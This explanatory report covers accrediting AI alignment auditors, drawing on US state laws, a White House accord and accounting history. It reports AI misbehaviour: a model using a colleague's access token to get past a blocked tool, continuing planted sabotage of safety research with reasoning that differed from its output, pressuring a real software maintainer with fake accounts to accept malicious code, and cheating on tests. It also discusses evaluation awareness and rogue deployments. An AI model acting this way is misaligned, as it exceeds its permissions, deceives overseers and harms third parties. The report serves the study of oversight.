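# Accreditation and professionalization of AI alignment auditors

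## What an alignment audit is and what accrediting an auditor means

An alignment audit is a broad investigation of whether an AI model has aims or habits that its developers did not intend. The auditor may be a person, a company, a charity or a government institute. Auditors use several methods to reach an overall judgement. Most of the work is on models from a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI systems, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta.

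Accreditation is formal recognition, by an authoritative body, that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify. Laboratories and product certifiers have been accredited for decades. Alignment auditors have no comparable system, although laws and company pledges of 2026 already call for independent auditors. In September 2026, Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard existed for a rigorous audit. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician Krywko interviewed, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. A company that wanted to know whether Chiodo or any other auditor was competent would have to rely on reputation.

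### What an alignment auditor looks for

A capability test measures what a model can do, while an alignment audit examines what it tends to do, especially when nobody has told it to and when it may think nobody is watching. The two overlap more than one might expect. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a suite of software tasks to estimate its time horizon, which is roughly the length of the longest task it can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and counted cheating, and METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same basic setup. Because cheating is a tendency rather than a skill, the capability test had revealed an alignment problem. An alignment auditor would start from that finding and investigate when the model cheats, whether it knows it is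 cheating, and whether it hides it.

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed written rules, for example whether it published the safety framework that the law requires and ran the tests it promised. A developer can pass with a badly misaligned model, because it can follow every rule and still miss the misalignment.

A review of company controls examines whether the developer would catch a model that misbehaved. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* separates this from alignment. To assess alignment, the assessor analyses a developer's internal incidents and asks whether training may have suppressed evidence of something worse. To assess control, the assessor asks whether AI agents inside the company could get away with serious harm. METR has done control work by attacking the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their own agents. It has also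 judged a developer's written reasoning without testing the model. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted copy of its case that Claude Opus 4.6 posed little danger, and METR commented on the evidence and the analysis.

Some exercises combine all of this. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a month-long pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with access to each company's most capable internal models. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) gives the pilot's conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without humans knowing.

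*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for making the broad version standard. It defines a frontier AI audit as one that uses deep access to non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Such an audit covers four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour (which includes alignment), information security, and social effects such as addiction. The paper favours auditing whole companies because risk arises from models, hardware and governance together, so an auditor who tests one component in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. That is a fair argument, but auditing whole companies makes accreditation harder, because someone skilled at reading a network's internal activity may not be good at reviewing a company's incident log. An accreditor would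 have to specify which of these jobs an auditor was accredited to do.

### An example: Claude Mythos 5

Developers usually publish a report, called a system card, with each new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, dated 9 June, describes one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the public and has extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 is for vetted partners. In the alignment assessment, which runs to more than a hundred pages, Anthropic examined whether the model showed hidden or undesirable goals, reasoned deceptively, knowingly cooperated with misuse, or tried to undermine safeguards or conceal dangerous abilities. Anthropic also looked for ways the model could frustrate the assessment itself.

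Anthropic did most of the work, with the access only a developer has: successive snapshots of the model, records of its training, its internal activity, and logs of how Anthropic's staff used it.

For the main behavioural test, Anthropic wrote about 1,450 instructions and gave each to two AI "investigators", which made about 2,900 investigations in all. The investigators set up scenarios, played the user and scored the results. In one scenario, Mythos 5 was working as a coding agent and found that a tool it needed was blocked for security reasons. It then found another employee's access token and used it, even though it had noted in its reasoning that doing so was "ethically questionable".

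In the review of training data, Anthropic looked mainly at how the model had behaved during training. It sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had older Claude models summarise each one and rate how worrying it looked. Several researchers then read the summaries. They found stretches of illegible reasoning but little sign of deception, and no clear evidence of unexpected coherent goals.

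Researchers also studied activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, which can carry information that the model's written output leaves out. In some cases, the activations indicated that Mythos 5 registered an action as a transgression while carrying it out. They also showed the model considering how a grader would mark it, though its output almost never mentioned this.

Interviews played a smaller part, mostly in a separate assessment of the model's welfare. Their weakness is that a model's self-reports may be inaccurate, and Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests for Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states.

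Two outside groups tested the model's behaviour using their own methods. Anthropic gave the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, a pre-release version with full access to its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. It also gave the institute a non-public interface that shows the probabilities the model assigns to certain words. The institute tested whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a laboratory used it for that work. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* explains that developers increasingly use AI for such research, and that a misaligned assistant could make later models less safe in ways that are hard to detect.

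Mythos 5 did not start sabotaging anything on its own in these tests. UK AISI then gave it transcripts in which it appeared to have already begun sabotage, and let it continue. Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for its predecessor, Mythos Preview, and 1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. In 69% of the cases where it continued and the planted transcript included reasoning, its own reasoning differed from its visible output. UK AISI was unsure what this meant for real use, where the model may never encounter such a situation, but called the increase noteworthy. This is probably the most useful alignment finding that outsiders contributed, and they chose the method themselves.

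The other group, Andon Labs, had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against two rival models. Fable 5 was the only one to propose fixing prices, after calling the practice "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation".

Anthropic reported that the whole assessment took over a hundred hours of expert work, including reading hundreds or thousands of transcripts. In its published statement, UK AISI did not report how long it had the model, which anyone judging the quality of its work would want to know.

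The conclusion was a long list of findings, a comparison with other models (about level with Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview) and a rating of overall alignment risk as "very low", rather than a pass or a fail. The executive summary said "low" until 25 June, when Anthropic corrected it to match the body of the card. A reader with only the test results could hardly have told which rating was right. By September, Anthropic had raised the rating to "low" in its *System Card* (2026) for the successor model, Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

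The outsiders supplied evidence but Anthropic wrote the verdict, so this was a self-assessment with outside contributions under Brundage and colleagues' definition, which requires third-party verification. Anthropic also controlled outside access. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that UK AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. The institute was involved again for Mythos 5.2 in November, judging by the outline of that model's card in Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026).

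### Who does this work now

The field is small. Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), written for an association of frontier developers, acknowledges that few organisations can do rigorous and secure outside assessments. The main ones are these:

- UK AISI, which tests models before release when developers agree to it.
- METR, which lists 15 model evaluation reports between March 2023 and September 2026. Twelve were done in partnership with the developer. The other three, all on Chinese models, had no company involvement.
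- Transluce, an independent nonprofit laboratory led by the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt.
- Apollo Research, known for testing whether models scheme against their users or developers.
- Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that maintains Petri, an open-source tool for automated behavioural audits. With UK AISI it ran Petri on Mythos 5 and on competing models.
- Andon Labs, which runs simulated businesses of the kind described above.

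An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it audits has a reason to please them. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and risk assessments, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to their models and let it use them for free, including for its own research and engineering. This makes METR less dependent on developers than fees would, though a developer could still withdraw the access. OpenAI's communications and legal staff also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.

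The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, divides what these groups do into confirmation (checking the developer's tests and reasoning), robustness (testing the same claims by other methods) and supplementation (lending expertise or staff that the developer lacks). METR's review of the sabotage report was confirmation, and UK AISI's sabotage tests come closest to robustness. Supplementation is useful, but an expert who helps a developer build its tests is poorly placed to audit them later.

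### Accreditation and its neighbours

Five words for official approval often stand in for one another. They mean different things:

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certification | A body formally states that a person, product or system meets a stated standard | An inspector approves a dairy farm, which may then put an organic label on its milk |
| Accreditation | An authoritative body recognises that an organisation is competent to audit, test or certify | A national accreditor assesses the laboratory that analyses a town's drinking water |
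| Registration | A person or firm enters a public list as a condition of practice, with or without a test of competence | A café in England registers with the local council, which cannot refuse it |
| Licensing | A government permits something that is otherwise illegal | A driving licence |
| Designation | A public authority names a particular body to do a particular job | The US immigration service names the doctors who may examine applicants for a green card |

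Registration gives the least assurance. When a café registers, the council knows that the business exists but has not yet checked its food. People most often confuse certification with accreditation. Brundage and colleagues use both terms when they recommend a "Frontier AI Auditor Accreditation Program" with tiered certifications and specialty endorsements. In this report, certification applies to people and accreditation to organisations.

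An accreditor examines an audit organisation's methods, staff, independence and past reports, and may send someone to watch an audit in progress. The audit organisation is responsible for its individual auditors. It trains them, or hires people whom a separate body has certified, and assigns them to work they can do. The auditors examine the developer and its model. Regulators, customers and the public then rely on the audit report, usually without being able to check it.

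An accreditor that approves an audit organisation vouches for the organisation, not for any particular model, and even a competent auditor can miss a model's hidden aim. Accreditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an accreditation and whose standards would need final government approval. The Mythos 5 audit had no accreditor. Anthropic decided which testers to let in and what to show them, and readers had to judge the testers for themselves.

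### What an accreditor needs before it can start

An accreditor needs a standard to judge an audit organisation against. Without one, it can still check that the organisation keeps records, follows its own procedures and declares its conflicts of interest, but an incompetent auditor can do all of that.

Accrediting alignment auditors requires facts and techniques that practitioners broadly agree on and can teach. The Frontier Model Forum noted in 2025 that, without technical standards, outside assessors structure their studies so differently that their results are difficult to compare.

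Accreditation needs a competence standard, which sets out what an auditor must know and be able to do, and how well. Chiodo offered Krywko a rough starting point: an audit team should include a counterpart for every role on the development team, because any role without one goes unaudited. This indicates which specialists an audit team needs, but not how skilled they must be.

It also needs validated methods. A method is validated when someone has tried it on cases with a known answer and measured how often it misses a real fault and how often it reports one that is not there. A clean result from an unvalidated method is hard to interpret. Anthropic found that its measures of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, did not agree with one another. UK AISI found that every model it tried could tell its sabotage tests from real use when asked to, so it could not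 be confident that good behaviour in those tests would carry over to deployment.

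## What laws and company commitments now require of AI auditors

Lawmakers and AI companies have acted on AI auditing even though there is no competence standard for auditors yet. In July 2026, Illinois passed a law that requires the largest frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. In September, California passed two laws about who may audit AI, and six companies signed an accord with President Trump that calls for outside auditors. Virginia has ordered a study of whether to license them. Of these measures, only the Illinois law requires anyone to be audited, and it lets the developer decide whether its auditor is competent.

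### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI). According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of control:

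1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor.

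Unlike the Illinois and California laws, the accord mentions alignment by name. But it places alignment in the first layer and the external auditor in the third. The auditor judges whether the company's monitoring works, so this is a review of company controls rather than an alignment audit. A good auditor would probably want to examine the model too, since it is hard to judge a monitoring system without knowing what it should catch. Mascellino's account includes no requirement that the company allow this.

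Mascellino reports no requirement about the auditor's qualifications. The term "auditor or evaluator" could cover both an accounting firm and METR, which would do very different work. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices for AI safety, so the companies under audit may write the standards their auditors apply.

The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a set of deadlines after its AI task force met the six companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

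| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
| --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team that monitors the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; announce a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls; try to convene an independent committee of the board to check compliance |

The companies are therefore due to hire their auditors a month before they have to settle the internal standards those auditors would presumably check. As Stan points out, the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

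In *Schellman CEO*, a Fortune article with a headline about the accord's "giant loophole", Avani Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that assesses companies' cybersecurity and sells accredited AI assurance. Desai therefore has a commercial interest in the answer, but it is the right question to ask of the accord.

### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

California and New York already required large AI developers to meet transparency and safety obligations. On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, which goes further by also requiring developers to pay an outsider to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

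The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies the audit duty to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. A company that reached similar capabilities with less computing power would not be covered. The duty starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

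The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the developer to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report with each new model, and avoid materially false or misleading statements about those risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

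This is a compliance audit, but it could lead an auditor to examine alignment in at least two ways. First, the framework must explain how the developer manages risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. If the developer promises alignment testing there, the auditor has to check that it was done. Second, the ban on misleading statements may require more of the auditor. If a developer publishes a statement that its model is very unlikely to escape human control, an auditor would need to examine the evidence behind it, and perhaps the model, to judge whether the statement was misleading. However, the act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an auditor could also check only the developer's paperwork.

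The auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit". The act's one example is experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety, which doesn't show that the auditor has ever found a problem in a model. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Alignment auditors have no standards by that name, although financial auditors do.

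No state body approves auditors in advance, whereas EU member states designate the notified bodies that assess products. The developer chooses its own auditor. The attorney general can sue a developer that fails to have the required audit, and could presumably argue that an audit by an incompetent firm did not count. That argument would come only after the audit was over, and the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest companies the act covers, with annual revenue of $500 million, a $1 million penalty is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

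Under the act's independence rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the fee may not depend on the result. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether METR's free use of developers' models would count. The act also has no rule against an auditor taking a job with the developer.

Auditors get access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may require them to read these materials on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. An alignment auditor would also want access to the model itself, its training snapshots and its internal activity, but a reluctant developer would have a decent case that these are not "reasonably necessary" to a compliance audit.

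The audit report must list the people who worked on it, the methods used, the kinds of information reviewed, and any conflicts of interest and how the auditor manages them. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Publication is useful even without an accreditor, because outsiders can at least see how the auditor worked and, unless the developer redacts the names, who did the work.

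*Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) says the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". That criticism is fair for alignment audits, but less so for much of what Illinois has ordered. Assessment firms have long checked whether companies follow their own written policies, and such a firm could do much of this audit by hiring a few specialists. The risk is that the public will mistake such an audit for a judgement on the model.

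### California: two laws and no duty to undergo an audit

On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813, which creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405, which creates a public register. Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate an AI auditor as an independent verification organization (IVO) if the auditor has "demonstrated expertise" in assessing the risks of an AI system or model. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) sets no date for the first designation, but it gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or removing an IVO.

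Applicants must submit their qualifications, the benchmarks and methods they intend to use, and documents that let the agency verify their claims. The agency must consider at least four things:

- how the applicant assesses risks and chooses its measures and methods
- whether it has staff with "sufficient technical expertise"
- how it manages conflicts of interest
- whether it is independent of the companies it assesses.

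An IVO may charge a company market rates but may not let the fee depend on the findings. It can lose its designation for reasons including misrepresentation in an audit report, poor record-keeping, cybersecurity lapses, and conduct that casts reasonable doubt on its competence.

So far this resembles accreditation, but the law leaves the difficult part, deciding what counts as sufficient expertise, to the agency and to working groups that must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The law does not mention an examination or a trial audit, though the agency could add one. The four criteria also concern a system or model "in operation", which may cause trouble because alignment auditors often do their most useful work before release. An agency that read the phrase narrowly could designate IVOs without checking whether they can assess an unreleased model.

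Earlier drafts would have given developers a strong reason to use these bodies. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes one in which the attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person showed otherwise. Legislators dropped the certification and the presumption. The enacted law gives developers a much weaker incentive to commission an audit, because an audit that follows a standard identified by the agency is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm.

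From 1 January 2029, California's AB 1405 bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering with the same agency (enacted text in CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). To register, an auditor pays a fee and provides contact details, the California laws it audits under, a description of its services in up to 500 words, any accreditations it holds, and its standard operating procedure. The procedure must explain the basis for claims about the accuracy, reliability or validity of the auditor's methods only if the auditor makes such claims.

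The agency does not test applicants, and it must publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement. The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes the two California laws as creating a state licensing process. The coalition's staff testified at hearings on both bills. The description is right only in that practising without registration will be illegal, and a reader might expect a licence to involve a test.

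A registered auditor must assign a team that collectively has the knowledge and skills the audit needs, including any specialised expertise. It must follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist. In its report, it must disclose anything in scope that it did not assess and any material gaps in its access, and it must keep its evidence for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register after giving it notice and a chance to fix the problem. The agency may also adopt further standards of competence, so it could later bring the register closer to accreditation without a new law.

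The independence rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. A registered auditor may not:

- audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship with that company that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence
- audit its own work, including an assessment that it materially designed for the company
- assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company in a role with material responsibility for the matter under audit.

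Individual auditors also may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on the audit. An earlier draft barred them from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, but legislators removed that rule. An auditor can now start work there the week after the audit ends, provided nobody discussed the job during the audit. This seems a significant concession because the field is small and has few employers.

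The law treats licensed accountants and accounting firms as meeting its requirements on independence and team competence if they follow their own profession's rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Those rules require professional competence, but an accountancy board is poorly equipped to judge whether a team knew how to look for a hidden objective in a neural network.

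### Would a "covered AI audit" include an alignment audit?

Both California laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that are set up for an AI system or model and are "necessary for compliance with state law". On the most natural reading, this excludes most alignment audits, because they examine the model itself rather than what the company has put in place around it.

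California's earlier frontier AI law, SB 53, requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with civil penalties for violations. If a developer commits in its framework to an alignment assessment before each release, the assessment becomes a process necessary for compliance with state law. Under the last part of the definition, someone hired to check whether the developer did the assessment properly would be conducting a covered AI audit.

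Some of the work described earlier shows where the line might fall. UK AISI's sabotage tests on Mythos 5 would be outside, because they tested the model's behaviour, not Anthropic's controls. METR's attacks on developers' monitoring systems would probably be inside, if the developer's framework relied on that monitoring. METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report is harder to place. METR was judging Anthropic's reasoning about a model, but if the framework required such reports, METR was also checking a process that the law made compulsory. The whole-company audit that Brundage and colleagues propose would be partly inside, which is probably enough to require registration.

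The boundary therefore depends on what each developer chooses to write in its framework. A developer that promises less alignment work leaves less for a registered auditor to examine. A person who does only behavioural testing may not need to register, and AB 1405's rules on independence and team competence would then not apply to them.

SB 813 also leaves unclear whether an organisation that does only alignment work can be an IVO. An IVO must be an "AI auditor", which the law defines as someone who conducts a covered audit, so such an organisation might not qualify. But under another clause, an IVO does not have to audit compliance with state law in order to register, and designation rests on expertise in assessing a model's risks, which suits alignment auditors well. Treating these organisations as eligible fits the law's purpose better. The agency could settle the question when it writes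 its criteria, and alignment auditors have good reason to ask it to.

### Virginia and the federal government

Virginia considered going further than California. As introduced in January 2026, HB 797 would have let IVOs apply for a licence from the state's information technology agency, with an advisory board to help the agency license and audit them, according to a summary by VPAP (2026), a nonprofit that tracks Virginia politics. The enacted version only directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to evaluate whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and what effect it would have (Virginia General Assembly, *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts*, 2026).

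The Virginia General Assembly told the commission to consider, among other things, existing standards for reducing AI risks, how people currently check whether those measures work, what other states do, and the cost. According to BillTrack50, a bill-tracking service, a February version of HB 797 added that if the commission favoured a framework, it should also assess whether licensing was practical. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a licensing bill in early 2027. For now, HB 797 imposes nothing on auditors or developers.

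At the federal level there are proposals and promises. The signatories of the White House accord accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn its measures into law. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for national rules when he signed the two September laws. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing and would place evaluators inside the companies.

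Illinois can let developers comply with future federal rules instead of its own if those rules are at least roughly equivalent and require independent third-party audits. The federal audits would have to cover the developer's assessment of catastrophic risks, which is closer to evaluating alignment than checking whether the developer published the right documents.

### Who has to show competence, and to whom

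| Instrument | Who must undergo an audit | Competence of the auditor | Independence | Registration or approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White House accord | Six signatories, by voluntary pledge | No requirement reported | Required | None reported |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers, yearly from 2028 | "Demonstrated competence", with no prior check by the state | No financial interest on either side; no fee tied to the result | None |
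| California SB 813 | Nobody | Applicants submit evidence to the state | One of the criteria for designation | Optional designation; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody | No test at registration; the auditor must assign a competent team | Detailed rules, with separate treatment for accountants | Compulsory registration for covered AI audits from 2029 |
| Virginia HB 797 | Nobody | Study only | Study only | Study only |

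Of these, only SB 813 has someone other than the auditor or its client decide in advance whether the auditor is competent. It is optional, and its criteria do not have to exist until 2028.

The six companies are due to hire their auditors a year before California must publish its criteria. The Illinois audit requirement takes effect on the day of California's deadline, so the first auditors hired under it will probably have no state designation. Later auditors could offer a California designation as evidence of the "demonstrated competence" that Illinois requires. This could become one of the designation's main uses, since California does not require anyone to hire an IVO.

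## Is there enough settled knowledge to set an audit standard?

The Illinois act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", a phrase from accounting. US regulators made accountants use it in 1941, before anyone had written the standards down, and the profession took seven years to write them. Alignment auditors could also adopt the phrase first and write the standards later, but they have less to build on. They share some tools and test designs but do not agree on how serious a finding has to be or on what a clean result means, mainly because models can often detect when they are being tested.

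### How accountants got their standards

In December 1938, investigators found that the president of McKesson & Robbins, a large American drug company, was a convicted swindler living under a false name. He had invented a trade in crude drugs. About $19 million of the company's $87 million in recorded assets did not exist. These false assets were listed as stock in warehouses and money owed by customers. Price Waterhouse had audited the company for years. Its auditors had checked the paperwork, which was normal at the time, but had not inspected the stock or written to the customers.

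The American Institute of Accountants made both checks normal practice in 1939. Two years later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) began requiring auditors to state whether they had followed generally accepted auditing standards. The institute then had to say what these were. Its members approved nine in 1948 and soon added a tenth:

- **General standards.** The auditor has adequate training and proficiency, keeps an independent attitude and takes due professional care.
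- **Fieldwork standards.** The auditor plans the work and supervises assistants, studies the company's internal controls, and gathers enough good evidence to support an opinion.
- **Reporting standards.** The auditor states whether the accounts follow accepted accounting principles and whether the company has applied them consistently, points out inadequate disclosures, and either gives an opinion on the accounts as a whole or explains why that is impossible.

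All ten standards fit on one page, and none explains how to do a specific task such as counting the stock in a warehouse. US auditors no longer use them in this form. For listed companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which also inspects accounting firms, adopted them in 2003 and has since replaced them with its own. For other companies, the profession rewrote them as broader principles that took effect in 2012. Most of the ideas survive in both versions.

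Such short standards work because accountants already agree on four other things:

- **The accounts.** Management prepares them under shared rules, so the auditor has something definite to check.
- **Materiality.** An error matters if it would probably influence a reasonable investor. Many auditors start from about 5% of pre-tax profit and adjust from there.
- **Evidence.** A letter from the company's bank counts for more than the finance director's word.
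- **The opinion.** It can be clean, qualified (clean with stated exceptions), adverse, or a disclaimer, which means the auditor could not get enough evidence to judge.

These are reasonable criteria for whether a field knows enough to write a standard. Newcomers should also be able to learn the work, and competent auditors who see the same evidence should usually reach the same conclusion.

### How alignment auditing compares

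The closest equivalent to a company's financial accounts in alignment auditing is a developer's written case that its model is safe. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview covers the ways the model might cause harm, how Anthropic monitored its training, and relevant abilities such as keeping secrets. An auditor can check the claims in such a document one by one, but no shared rules specify what it must contain. An alignment auditor who thinks a developer has ignored an important risk can therefore only argue that it should be included, whereas a financial auditor can cite the rule a company broke by leaving a debt off its balance sheet.

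Materiality is less settled. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk describes a disaster, but an auditor will usually see only a faint sign that one is possible. Anthropic's alignment researchers ask whether a situation like the one in a worrying transcript could plausibly arise in real use, and whether the model would behave the same way outside the audit. Both questions belong in a standard, although auditors often cannot answer the second. Developers' own thresholds can be vague too. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic did not say how much worse Mythos 5.2's results on biological threats would need to be to trigger the next risk level.

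An incident in July 2026 shows how hard it is to weigh evidence even when the facts are clear. UK AISI was testing Mythos 5's hacking skills by asking it to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left internet access on, as was its normal practice then. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. UK AISI (2026) reports that in the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software maintainer and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. The institute says no real-world harm followed.

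*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the exercise in simulation to test the defence that the model thought its targets were simulated. Mythos 5 often did reason that the people were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and an audit standard could adopt that rule unchanged.

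Anthropic investigated the same incident separately. Both teams found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the teams, two of the most capable in the field, disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of the test. The distinction matters to an auditor because improved training would mean the problem had been fixed, while test awareness would mean it had become harder to detect.

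Alignment auditors have no standard form of opinion either. "Very low" and "low" are Anthropic's own terms. But at least one outside evaluator has done something close to disclaiming an opinion. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) notes that the evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable. A US listed company whose auditor disclaims an opinion has not met the SEC's filing requirements, but AI developers face no equivalent rule.

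Researchers have measured how often auditors find objectives deliberately planted in a model, but nobody knows what objectives an ordinary model has, so the error rate for ordinary models is unknown. Financial auditing is not much better off, since nobody knows how many frauds its auditors miss. But financial auditors do have good ways to detect some familiar tricks. For example, a dishonest company can move stock from one warehouse to another ahead of the auditor, so auditors count both on the same day. Alignment auditors have no equally reliable way to handle a model that recognises the audit.

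### A review of published AI audits

Research on AI auditing more generally is also fragmented. In *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) reviewed audits that examine how an AI system's parts work together and with their surroundings. They searched six databases in November 2024 and added documents from their own collection. Of the 4,259 documents screened, three reviewers selected 58.

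Those 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches to auditing and list 33 qualities to assess, including accuracy and trust. The average document lists seven, and one lists 18. Fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. About two-thirds propose a method rather than apply an existing one. Fewer than half use the word "auditor", and most of those do not describe the auditor's position, qualifications or skills.

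Davis and colleagues contrast this with aviation, where auditors work to a common standard and complete set training. The comparison is fair, but the review is weak evidence about alignment auditing. Less than 30% of the documents cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems, and healthcare is the most common application. The search also predates the current alignment tools, and the reviewers excluded formal standards from the main standards bodies. The review does show that a field can produce many audit methods over several years without settling on any of them. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) take a different approach in *Can AI be Auditable?* but reach a similar view, that AI auditing lacks the standardised tools, metrics, processes and expertise that financial auditors have.

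### Why a clean result may mean little

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that its actions will have no consequences. Either way, the auditor learns less about how the model will act once people rely on it.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that models can recognise tests. They showed 12 models transcripts of 413 tests and 333 real uses, and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, a model would rate the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Claude Opus 4.6 did best. Within the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families, the newest model always scored highest, so models released since are probably better.

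It is hard to measure whether models can tell tests from real use. Every model judged Claude's transcripts to be more like real use, whatever the task, and questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another. Li and colleagues also assume that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

Auditors can also look for signs of test awareness inside a model. Heidari and colleagues did this with six models whose internal workings are open to researchers. In every model, activations at some layer distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversation reasonably well. But at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of test awareness, and the internal signal hardly predicted which outputs did. The link may look weak partly because the models so rarely mentioned tests. Even so, an auditor who reads only a model's outputs will miss most of what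 its activations reveal.

A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites earlier work in which the rate of complying with requests differed by more than one percentage point between the two settings for only five of 25 models. It also cites a finding that a model's stated awareness of being tested has limited effect on its behaviour.

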